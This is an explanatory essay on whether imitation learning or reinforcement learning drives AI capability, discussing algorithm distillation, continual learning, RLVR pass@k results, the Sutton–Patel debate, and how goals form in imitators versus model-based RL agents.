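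Gwern Branwen thought Byrnes overestimated how hard it is to put search into a network, and sketched how an LLM could do it in Go. A board has 361 points, so the model can write out a position and estimate the value of each move in several hundred tokens, and a context window of 200,000 tokens can hold about 200 positions. The model could write down the positions that follow from its 14 most promising moves, then from the 14 best continuations of each, for 196 positions at the second step. It would use these to correct its first estimates, for example by raising the value of the fourth move by 0.01. It would then train on the corrected version, so its next search would start from better estimates.

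Byrnes didn't disagree, because he had claimed only that something must change the model's weights, and this scheme does. The model copies the results of its own search, as AlphaGo Zero did, without a human or a recorded AlphaZero to imitate.

Wyeth at first thought Byrnes was talking about existing methods. When Byrnes explained that he also meant future imitation learners, Wyeth said the test would succeed as long as the student could use AlphaZero's chess simulator and play about as many games as AlphaZero does. This changes the test, because Byrnes's student has to improve without playing. A student that plays millions of games finds out which of its moves win, which gives it a great deal of information that isn't in the recordings.

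In 2026 Wyeth explained his idea in more detail. Engineers would start with a system that already updates itself well as it runs, then train it to imitate people over long periods, including how they get better at things, so that the training adjusts how the system learns. Byrnes described this as taking a family of learning algorithms with adjustable settings and using imitation to find the settings that best match the teacher. He agreed that this could work in principle if the teacher's algorithm belongs to the family. Wyeth accepted Byrnes's description and agreed that somebody must first supply a strong continual learning algorithm. He thought that notes in a context window would probably not be enough.

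By then they had come to mostly agree about today's models. Neither expects a frozen transformer to learn for years as a person does. They still disagree about whether anyone can build a family of algorithms that includes something close to human learning, and then find the right member by imitation. Wyeth sees no reason in principle why this couldn't be done. But his plan makes imitation less important for capability. If engineers already had such a strong learner, they could apply it to any subject, and imitating people would mainly serve to make it learn and act in a human way.

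Byrnes then asked why, if the plan worked, one wouldn't have a million imitations of Joe solve the problem at a hundred times normal speed. Wyeth answered that running many short imitations in parallel would be powerful but would sacrifice a lot of capability compared with easier options. Faithfully imitating one person for a thousand years might not be possible, because nobody has lived that long and it isn't clear what the right continuation would be. The sealed datacentre would have a milder version of this problem, because there are records of societies that lasted for centuries, but none of a society in which the same minds kept working for a hundred years.

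### Students trained on learning histories

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind tried to copy learning directly. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran an RL algorithm on many separate tasks and saved everything it did, from its first clumsy attempts to the end of training. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it, by minimising

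$$-\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\right),$$

where $n$ numbers the tasks, $o_t$ is what the teacher observed at step $t$, and $h_{t-1}$ is the history up to then. This is behavioural cloning with a very long memory. Since the teacher gets better over the course of each history, a student that predicts it accurately has to predict the improvement as well. The student then faces new tasks with its weights frozen.

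In one of these tasks, called Dark Room, the player moves around a nine-by-nine grid and knows its own position but not where the goal is. It gets 20 moves per attempt and a reward for reaching the goal. Another task resembles a row of ten slot machines. In 95% of training cases, the odd-numbered machines paid out more often, while in the test the even-numbered ones did. The student still learned which machine to play. A model trained only on expert play, with no record of how the expert had learned, did poorly. Laskin and colleagues also report that their students needed less experience than their teachers.

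On its face this refutes Byrnes, but he isn't persuaded. Suppose someone watches a friend spend an hour discovering how to defeat a monster in a video game, then sits down and defeats it in five minutes. They have learned how to defeat that monster, and not necessarily how to work out such things for themselves. Dark Room has only 81 possible goals, so a student that already knows what kind of task it faces has to find out just

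$$\log_2 81 \approx 6.3 \text{ bits}.$$

A harder version, with a hidden key and a hidden door, has 6,561 combinations, or 12.7 bits. The student can know everything else in advance, including how to walk to any square and that it helps to return to one that gave a reward. Also, a student that learns faster than its teacher doesn't necessarily end up with a better policy. Laskin and colleagues' method is to train each teacher until it reaches the best possible policy, which leaves the student nothing better to discover.

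Byrnes suggested a simple experiment to separate the two. Stop the recordings while the teacher is still well short of its best, and see whether the student carries on past the last performance it saw. A later version of the method comes close to this by accident. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, work out that the ideal student chooses actions with probability

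$$\pi^*(a \mid x) = \sum_M P(M \mid x)\, P_\phi(a \mid x, M).$$

The student uses the history $x$ to infer which task $M$ it is in, then does what the teacher $\phi$ would do there. In the key-and-door task, the teacher was poor, which the researchers say held the student back. Two rival methods earned more reward, but one required the best actions during training and the other required a target score. The student seems to have inherited its teacher's weakness, though this isn't quite the experiment Byrnes wants, because a teacher that has stopped improving gives its student no upward trend to continue.

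Ma's team had a more encouraging result with slot machines. Their student compresses older experience into a small memory and carries it forward, somewhat as a recurrent network does. They interrupted each run of 100 plays halfway through with a stretch of meaningless steps. A student trained with interruptions of 50 steps did as well as its teacher when the interruption lasted 100 or 200. An ordinary transformer that could see the whole training history at once got much worse. A commenter on Byrnes's post described a similar result with a small recurrent network, which learned to imitate the same teacher for 50 steps and kept learning up to step 100.

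A student can therefore run a copied learning rule for longer than it ever saw its teacher run it. But this teacher's rule, UCB, only tracks each machine's number of plays and average payout, and favours machines with a high average and those it has seldom tried. Running it for longer just means updating these numbers. Byrnes distinguishes this kind of tracking from building new knowledge, and the task requires no new concepts.

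Another commenter offered two more systems, GLA and OmniRL, as counterexamples. In GLA, the student appeared to outperform its teacher, but the commenter later conceded that he had misread the graph, which probably left out the later and better part of the teacher's training that the student had also seen. OmniRL trained on randomly generated tasks and could then learn quite different kinds of tasks, but it did no better than a competent RL program trained on each task separately.

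None of these cases provides good evidence that a student surpassed everything its teacher had shown it. Byrnes's conclusion that the central idea of this research doesn't work is too strong, though, because most of the experiments used tasks on which a student couldn't have shown this ability even if it had it. The experiment he proposed would be cheap to run.

The method would be harder to scale up to human teachers. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that producing enough histories can take thousands of RL training runs. People leave few such histories, because nobody's writings record every step by which they came to understand their subject. The paper also warns that the ability to learn from context is unstable and can fade during training, with the network relying instead on what its weights contain.

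### Letting the weights change

If frozen weights are the obstacle, developers can unfreeze them. The oldest objection to this is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on a new task loses its ability to do earlier ones. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a 2026 essay, forgetting has become less serious because large pretrained networks forget much less than the small ones researchers used to study. In the essay's view, models are weakest at cumulative learning, where each thing learned makes the next easier to learn, as when a mathematician learns a hundredth concept faster than the first.

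One method it describes is context distillation, which moves what a model has read into its weights. Let $c$ be a document, such as the manual for an unusual boiler, and let $s$ be a question about it. Developers train a new copy of the model to answer without the manual as the old copy answers with it, by minimising the average over many questions of the divergence

$$D\left(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid c, s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\right).$$

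If the model names the correct valve with 90% probability when it can see the manual and 20% when it can't, training raises the 20% towards 90%.

Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI published in February 2026, does something similar without a separate round of training for each document. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a large weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, giving $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, they contain 65,536 numbers together. In Doc-to-LoRA, a second network reads the document and outputs $A$ and $B$. It has learned to predict roughly what weight changes training would have produced.

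Whether these methods are still imitation depends on whom the model copies. Context distillation counts as imitation if the test is what the training signal rewards, because the signal rewards matching a demonstrator. But the demonstrator is the model itself with a document in its context, not a person. The second network in Doc-to-LoRA comes closer to what Byrnes says can't be done, because it copies the outcome of a learning process. One commenter wondered whether a network of this kind could learn how the weights of 10,000 deep Q networks change during training, and then apply such changes repeatedly. That would be imitation of learning in the fullest sense, and would go far beyond absorbing the facts in a document.

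Distillation can't give a model an understanding that it lacked with the document in context, so a model that can't follow a linear algebra textbook won't learn the subject by distilling it. Distillation could still help with long chains of concepts. A model that had understood the first chapter and distilled it into its weights could start the second with all its layers available for the new material, much as the student does after a month of study. Wyeth leans weakly towards thinking that occasional fine-tuning, or distilling a model's own reasoning, will be enough for continual learning. Byrnes agrees that running such updates in a loop is a real continual learning algorithm, since ordinary code keeps changing the weights, but he doesn't expect a closed group of LLMs to get new and useful concepts into their own weights that way.

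A network can also learn how to change its own weights, as Wyeth's proposal requires. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, built one that rewrites a weight matrix $W$ after every example it reads:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t - \bar v_t) \otimes \phi(k_t).$$

Here $k_t$ selects what to change, $\bar v_t$ is what the matrix currently stores there, $v_t$ is what should replace it, and $\sigma(\beta_t)$ sets the size of the change. The network computes all of these from its current weights, so each change builds on the one before, and the number of sequential steps grows with the number of examples instead of being limited by the number of layers. Ordinary training sets only the starting matrix $W_0$.

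On a standard test in which a network learns to recognise handwritten digits a few at a time, this learned method forgot less and scored higher than hand-designed methods. Irie and colleagues say that it needs scaling up, and they discuss its limitations relative to methods that build on large pretrained models. They trained it to give correct labels on both the newest task and earlier ones, not to imitate a learner. So training can find a rule by which a network usefully changes its own weights, at least for small image tasks, but nobody has shown that copying people would lead to such a rule.

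The sealed datacentre also needs a way to choose what to train on. The essay on continual learning points out that developers can't distil every context into a model. Something has to select the ideas worth keeping, and a new science has no textbook to check them against. Byrnes expects that if models kept whatever seemed right to them, their errors would compound until the whole project went wrong. He thinks the selection has to depend on whether ideas work when someone acts on them.

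## What reinforcement learning adds to imitation

Commercial models are trained with both imitation and RL, so their achievements don't show how much each contributed. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes writes that when a 2025 LLM does something skilful, 99% of the reason is that it is imitating what a person would have written in similar circumstances, and the other 1% is post-training.

### Counting the contributions in bits

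Byrnes supports the figure with an example whose numbers he calls somewhat made up. If a prompt asks for a difficult proof, a network with random weights would write a correct one with probability $10^{-50}$. Pretraining raises the probability to 0.1%, RLHF to 1%, and RLVR to 30%.

One way to compare the stages is to count how many times each one doubles the probability. Each doubling is one bit:

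$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-50}} \approx 156, \qquad \log_2\frac{0.01}{0.001} \approx 3.3, \qquad \log_2\frac{0.30}{0.01} \approx 4.9.$$

Pretraining supplies 156 of about 164 bits, or 95%, but the example overstates the random network's chance of success. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $10^{-50}$ is the chance of producing ten particular tokens in a row, and a difficult proof takes hundreds. A more realistic starting probability would push pretraining's share above 99%, even allowing for the many ways to word a proof.

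However, bits are a poor measure of how useful each stage was, though they are a reasonable measure of how far it narrowed down what the model might write. Most of those bits have little to do with mathematics. A model that has only learned to write grammatical English has already ruled out nearly everything the random network might produce, but it still can't prove anything. Any doubling of probability also counts as one bit, whether from $10^{-50}$ to $2 \times 10^{-50}$ or from 15% to 30%, but only the second would matter to a mathematician using the model. Before RLHF and RLVR, she would have to read about a thousand attempts to find a correct proof, and afterwards about three.

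### Learning from right and wrong answers

In the most common form of RLVR, the model makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same problem. An automatic check gives each attempt a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then compares each attempt with the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j.$$

The update makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if $A_i$ is negative. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its $A_i$ is $7/8$ and each of the others has an $A_i$ of $-1/8$. If all eight fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

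If a model with a 0.1% chance of success answers in groups of eight attempts, about one group in 125 will contain at least one right answer, whereas a model with a chance of $10^{-50}$ would almost certainly never produce one. So in Byrnes's example, RLVR has right answers to reinforce only because pretraining came first.

In 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek showed that developers can apply RL directly to a base model, without any supervised fine-tuning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, credit DeepSeek's work on the R1 model with introducing this "zero" setting. The name is a little misleading, because AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, while DeepSeek's model had already been trained on a large part of what people have written. Models trained in the zero setting often stop, identify a mistake and try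 another approach, but several studies that Yue and colleagues cite found the same behavior in the base models.

A company could use most of its computing power on RL and still get most of its model's knowledge from text. Sutskever repeated reports in 2025 that RL had overtaken pretraining in computing power, but *Foom & Doom 2* points out that RLVR uses its computing power mostly to generate attempts, and makes relatively few changes to the weights. Each attempt also yields little information. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, learning whether an attempt passed gives 0.08 bits on average, even if the attempt was 10,000 tokens long, whereas pretraining corrects the model at every token. Byrnes adds that his rule of thumb might stop being true if RLVR grows enough.

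### Giving the base model more attempts

If RLVR mostly makes rare successes common, a base model should be able to match the trained model by trying many times. Yue and colleagues tested this on mathematics, programming and questions about images, mostly with Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Their measure, called pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem on which each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of this is

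$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 10.2% of 821 olympiad-level problems on the first attempt, and 28.3% after 450 steps of reinforcement learning (RL). Neither model had trained on these problems. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved more than the RL-trained model, 69.1% compared with 63.9%. The base model also overtook the trained one across model families and subjects, usually within tens or hundreds of attempts. Six RL algorithms gave similar results.

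Reinforcement learning (RL) can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. It will nearly always fail on the first attempt, but in 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If RL then raises its chance on one problem to 90% and lowers its chance on the other to zero, its average score on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%, but it can now solve only one of the two problems, however many attempts it makes.

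Yue and colleagues also looked at which problems each model could solve. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19 of those same 23. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and each model had 1,024 attempts per problem, so blind guessing would find the right answer to a given problem 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution to five of the six they could judge. They saw the same pattern in programming, where it is nearly impossible to guess code that passes every test.

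"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in its current form, doesn't give models new ways of reasoning. Distillation did, by training a small model to reproduce the written reasoning of a stronger one. The distilled model scored well above its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. Distillation is a form of imitation, so in these experiments imitation added abilities, while RL made existing ones more reliable. But the stronger model was DeepSeek's R1, which had been trained with RL.

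These results only partly support the pure claim. A model trained by imitation alone can produce correct answers to most problems in a hard competition, but somebody has to pick the right answer out of a thousand. Yue and colleagues could do so because they had the answers. A base model working on an open problem would have to choose without an answer key. Where a computer can check a proof or run a test, it can pick the answer, but then the system no longer relies solely on imitation.

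### New problems gained and old ones lost

The total number of solvable problems can fall even while a model learns to solve some new ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tracked individual problems. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary RLVR. A larger number that had been solvable stopped being so, and the gains therefore didn't show in the total.

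They argue that if a model solves a problem even once in eight attempts, it would almost certainly solve it within 256. More training on that problem can't increase the number of problems the model can solve within that limit, but it keeps concentrating probability on the solutions the model already produces most often, and rarer approaches disappear. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, the average first-attempt score on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the score with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

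When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, its score with 256 attempts per problem rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The model could learn from these failures because the researchers scored each wrong answer $-1$ instead of comparing it with the average for the eight attempts. Training then makes the wrong answers less likely and leaves more probability for other answers. With 256 attempts per problem, a model trained with a refined version of the method solved 63.3% of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, three more than the base model, which solved 53.3%. On three other benchmarks, it scored within half a point of the base model.

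Solving a problem after RL that the base model failed 256 times also doesn't prove that the ability is new. If the base model has a one in 1,000 chance of success on each attempt, it will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. Fewer attempts are even weaker evidence. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the likeliest token, but got right after RL. The base model solved all 29 when it was sampled 64 times on each. Much of the early improvement came from putting answers in the expected format. Another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper describes as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

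A few well-chosen demonstrations may help RL extend what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. In each of three rounds, the researchers found problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, showed it a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran RL on problems of suitable difficulty. This raised the average score with 256 attempts by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of the gain may come from the choice of problems instead of the worked solutions. But RL has nothing to reinforce when every attempt in a group fails, and a few demonstrations can give the model its first successes. The paper also cites evidence that longer, carefully controlled RL can extend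 what a model can solve without demonstrations.

### How rare a success can be

Byrnes's example puts the proof's probability after pretraining at 0.1%. Whether RL can build on a success that rare depends on how many attempts it gets. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured this in a world simple enough to control completely. They trained tiny language models on nine million text games, in which a player meets obstacles such as a locked chest and has a key and a hammer. The key normally works 80% of the time. Occasionally the lock has changed, and then only the hammer works. If one lock in 20 has changed, two failures with the key raise the probability that this one has changed to

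$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^2} \approx 57\%,$$

so the player should switch to the hammer.

The researchers wrote the training games themselves, so they could control how often players switched in time. When players switched in one of every 23 decisions after two failures, nine out of ten RL runs with small groups learned to switch. When they did so in at most one of every 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. In those runs, RL kept rewarding the key and reduced the already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

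The expected number of groups containing at least one attempt that switched and won predicted whether a run would learn to switch. A tenth of runs learned with 10 such groups, half with about 35, and nine tenths with 80. Where timely switches made up one decision in 232, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave new runs four or eight times as much training, and 15 of 20 learned to switch. They estimate that if timely switches were ten times rarer still, half the runs would learn with about 40 times the original training.

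If the figure of 35 held for Byrnes's proof, RL with groups of eight would need about 35,000 attempts to have an even chance of learning from successes that occur 0.1% of the time, which is affordable. If successes occurred once in a billion attempts, it would need about 35 billion. These numbers are only illustrations, because the figure comes from tiny models in a toy world and changes with the training recipe. But they show that when RL seems unable to discover something, the reason may be that nobody has paid for enough attempts.

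### When a sharper skill becomes a new one

A model gives every possible text some probability, so no correct answer is strictly new to it. Yue and colleagues note that even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. Any useful definition of a new ability must therefore limit the number of attempts.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) count an ability as new if the base model fails in all 128 attempts and the trained model succeeds at least once in eight. They then show how RL could produce such an ability just by making the model more reliable at steps it can already do. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, its chance of getting all five right is $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 70%, that chance becomes $0.7^5$, or about 17%.

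To test this, they invented four systems of algebra, including one based on the moves of a Rubik's cube and another on distances written in a cipher. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with RL on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the chained problems that a base model had failed 128 times, 22.6% met the definition of a new ability after training, and the average success rate on those was 60%. Models also got worse at some single operations they had already mastered, especially the Llama and Gemma models.

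The effect is far larger for longer chains. With 20 steps and a 30% chance of success on each, the model would solve the whole problem about once in 29 billion attempts, so RL on the whole problem would have nothing to reward. If RL on the single steps first raised each chance to 70%, the model would succeed about once in 1,250 attempts, which is often enough for RL on the whole problem to work. So RL can teach a model solutions that the base model would not produce in any practical number of attempts, provided that the model can already do each step some of the time and somebody can check the steps separately.

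Sharpening can also spread to cases that RL never rewarded. In the games with the chest, when a run succeeded, the model nearly always learned to switch tools for all nine kinds of obstacle at once. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during RL, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues think RL had strengthened a general skill of trying the other tool after the usual one fails.

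Researchers have looked inside trained models for signs of new abilities, with mixed results. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes which outputs a model produces but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features whose scores for involvement in reasoning were near zero early in RL and clearly positive by the end, and interprets them as behaviours that RL built from scratch. The two studies measured different things, so both could be right. The 13 features might also have existed in the base model and had some other use.

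*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that RL sharpens the model's choices where the base model already succeeds, and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of the base model's abilities. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) similarly says that models may learn to combine skills from pretraining, but that it remains unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

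This is good evidence for a modest version of the foundation claim, that imitation gives RL its first successes and RL turns them into abilities the base model didn't have in any practical sense. For AGI in the sense used here, learning to solve some problems would have to make harder ones learnable, round after round, including problems that nobody has solved. RL does change the weights, which Byrnes says open-ended learning requires. But Cai's team ran three rounds with a teacher who knew the solutions, and the inhabitants of the sealed datacentre would have no such teacher.

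### Sutton's objection and Patel's reply

Sutton rejects the idea that imitation gives RL a good start. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, Patel suggested to him that imitation supplies a "prior", a stock of reasonable approaches that lets a model get some answers right, and that experience can then build on it. Sutton answered that a prior has to be an initial belief about some truth. An LLM learns what a person did in a given situation. Nothing in that training defines a right thing to say, so in his view there is no truth for the prior to be a belief about. An RL agent has a reward, which makes some actions right and others wrong, and a system that predicts events can compare its predictions with what happens.

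Sutton also said that a model's weights stay the same during a conversation, even if it gets a reply to which it would have assigned a very low probability. Patel said that models do adjust within their context, for instance when they abandon one approach to a mathematics problem and try another. This didn't satisfy Sutton, who counts an output as a prediction only if the system changes when that output turns out to be wrong.

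Patel also suggested that predicting the next token is "very short-horizon RL", since the model makes a guess and training corrects it. The mathematics partly supports him. Suppose a model guesses one token after the text $s$ and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the writer's token $a^*$, and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is $\pi_\theta(a^* \mid s)$, and RL changes the weights in the direction

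$$\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s) = \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s).$$

Imitation uses the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s)$, where $a^*$ is the right token and $s$ is the context. If RL rewards only the right token, its expected gradient is the same vector multiplied by $\pi_\theta(a^* \mid s)$, the probability the model gives that token. When that probability is one in 100,000, the imitation gradient is 100,000 times as large, because imitation gives the model the right token, while RL only shows whether the model's guess was right.

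This comparison leaves out the effect of actions. During pretraining, the model's predictions don't change the text that comes next, so it can't learn where its own choices lead. When Patel suggested that LLMs have a goal, predicting the next token, Sutton replied, "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." The reward in this comparison is also for agreeing with the writer, who may be wrong, so a model that confidently repeats a common myth can get the full reward.

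Sutton's objection has force against the pure claim but much less against models trained with RLVR, because a unit test or a known answer supplies the missing goal and truth. Patel pointed out to him that a model had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and so presumably had the goal of getting problems right. Sutton granted that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he thinks mathematics is a special case, because a mathematician can compute the consequences of an assumption, much as a Go program computes the consequences of a move, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

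Software is partly like mathematics, because a program's behaviour follows from its code, and partly empirical, because running a program is often the quickest way to find out what it does. Models trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning can now finish software tasks that take a person about a week, so the combination works well beyond competition mathematics. It has worked best where a computer can check the result, as Sutton would expect. An olympiad medal can't show whether a model can invent concepts, because the problem setters already have solutions.

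Patel and Sutton also disagreed about human learning. Patel thinks children begin by imitating, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely. Each generation copies its elders and makes small improvements. Sutton accepted this account but called imitation a small addition to trial and error, which people share with squirrels. Infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them which movements to make. Henrich's account is much like the foundation claim, since imitation passes on what is known and experience adds to it. But an LLM starts by copying, without the years of trial and error that a young hunter has already had.

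Sutton's main argument is historical. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that methods that rely on human knowledge eventually lose to methods that make better use of growing computing power. Patel replied that supporters of LLMs also expect most future computing power to go into learning from experience, and asked why that learning couldn't start from an LLM. Sutton said that it could in principle, but that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it and fall behind. He and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, had already named the alternative the "era of experience".

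This forecast favours the replacement claim, and Yue and colleagues offer a reason why the lock-in might be technical as well as psychological. During RL, a pretrained model mostly tries what its training text makes likely. An attempt that departs far from that text is usually nonsense and earns no reward, so RL pushes the model back towards familiar approaches. Yue and colleagues suggest better exploration, and agents that interact with an environment over many turns, as possible remedies. A learner that had never imitated anyone wouldn't have this bias. But there are so many possible texts that it would almost never produce a right answer by chance, so it would need some other way to get its first reward.

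## Where goals come from in an imitator and in a reinforcement learner

A base model can write a three-page letter in which a customer keeps pressing for a refund, despite Sutton's complaint that pretraining gives a model no goal. The model gets the customer's goal from the people who wrote its training text, while an RL agent gets its goals from its reward. Byrnes bases much of his forecast about AGI on this difference.

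### One network and one kind of correction

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The queue for ice cream was short, so Ahmed joined it," and the model gives the word "joined" a probability of 40%. Training changes the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $a$ is "joined", $s$ is the text before it and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the change. If the probability rises to 41%, the model has become slightly better at predicting what people do when they see a short queue. It has also become slightly more likely to write that a character joins one, because the program that generates text draws from the same probabilities. No other part of the system works out whether joining is a good idea.

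Ahmed joined the queue because he believed it led to ice cream and he wanted some. He would have walked past if he thought the van had sold out or if he disliked ice cream. The sentence records only what he did, so the model learns to reproduce what his belief and desire together produced. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes writes that human-like desires and beliefs "come along for the ride" because they underlie the behaviour that the model copies. A network may well learn to represent Ahmed's beliefs and desires separately, since this would help it predict what he does when the van runs out. But pretraining has no signal that corrects only one of them.

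Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model with the same gradient as imitation learning, weighted by each attempt's relative score. Reward and imitation therefore shape the same weights, and RL doesn't create a separate place for goals. Nobody can tell afterwards which of the model's tendencies came from reward and which from imitation.

### A world model, a value function and a planner

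In model-based RL, programmers build separate parts for predicting the world and for judging it. Byrnes describes such an agent in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. Its world model and value function are different structures in memory, so an engineer could locate each one even if she couldn't interpret its contents.

In the simplest version, the world model is a table of probabilities. After taking action $a$ in situation $s$, the agent corrects its probability for every situation $s'$ that might have followed:

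$$P(s' \mid s,a) \leftarrow P(s' \mid s,a) + \eta\,\big[o(s') - P(s' \mid s,a)\big],$$

where $o(s')$ is 1 for the situation that did follow and 0 for the others. Reward plays no part in this rule.

The value function $V(s)$ estimates the total reward to expect from situation $s$ onwards. When the agent receives a reward $r$ and moves to $s'$, it makes the correction

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,\big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big],$$

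where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, as it did for the deep Q network. The expression in brackets is the reward prediction error, which is positive when things turn out better than the agent expected.

The planner uses both parts to choose the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\hat r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted immediate reward. The agent also learns this prediction from experience, and needs it because it can't query its reward function about situations it only imagines. Byrnes compares this to someone who expects not to enjoy a film a second time but then likes it even more.

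Suppose a woman called Dana works this way and notices an ice cream van in a park. Her world model predicts a 50% chance that queueing will get her an ice cream, because the van often runs out. Having an ice cream is worth 10 points to her, leaving without one is worth 0, and waiting subtracts 3. With $\gamma = 1$, queueing scores $0.5 \times 10 - 3 = 2$. A walk by the pond scores 2.5, so she goes for the walk.

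On her way she sees Ahmed get his ice cream. With $\eta = 0.2$, her probability of getting one rises from 50% to 60%. Queueing now scores 3, so she turns back and joins the queue. She gets an ice cream too, which raises the probability to 68%. But she enjoys it less than she expected, by 2 points, so its value falls from 10 to $10 + 0.2 \times (8 - 10) = 9.6$.

Watching Ahmed changed Dana's 50% estimate of her chance of getting ice cream, but not the value of 10 she placed on it. If she had disliked ice cream and valued it at zero, queueing would have scored $-3$ even if she were certain to get it, and she would have gone to the pond however many happy customers she saw.

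The reward itself never appears in Dana's plans. Byrnes pictures the value update as a demon that edits the agent's desires whenever they don't match the reward. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it adjusts the value of whatever the agent was just thinking about. An agent trained like this usually ends up wanting things that have led to reward, such as ice cream, and not necessarily reward itself. A child learns early that sweets feel good, and may learn years later that certain brain signals accompany that feeling. By then the thought of sweets already predicts the reward, so there is no prediction error left to make the signals attractive in their own right.

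Working systems divide the job in a similar way. According to *ARYA* (2026), DreamerV3 has one component that models how situations follow each other, another that predicts reward, and an "actor-critic" pair that chooses actions and estimates their value. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be more like MuZero than like LLMs. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learns its own model of a game and plans with it.

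### Why people copy each other

Byrnes thinks humans are model-based reinforcement learners. In his account, the neocortex learns a world model from scratch during a person's life, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the rewards, for example by making food pleasant to a hungry person. The details of this hypothesis are disputed. Some researchers who accept that the brain uses reinforcement learning think the basal ganglia help select actions without using a model.

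Byrnes gives the example of a queue for ice cream. Someone without social drives who sees Ahmed standing in it learns that queueing is possible, that it leads to ice cream after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. These facts give a reason to queue only to someone who already wants ice cream. Similarly, seeing a river go over a waterfall doesn't make anyone want to jump. Knowing what Ahmed thinks and feels doesn't change this, because his wishes are further facts about the world. Hunters, for example, imagine what an animal wants in order to kill it.

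Most people do have social drives, so they react to Ahmed in other ways too. They may pity him because he looks sad, or decide that the queue is for losers. Byrnes explains this by saying that they find fitting in with others rewarding in itself. If Dana disliked ice cream but her friends were in the queue, and being with them was worth 6 points, queueing would score 3 overall and she would join.

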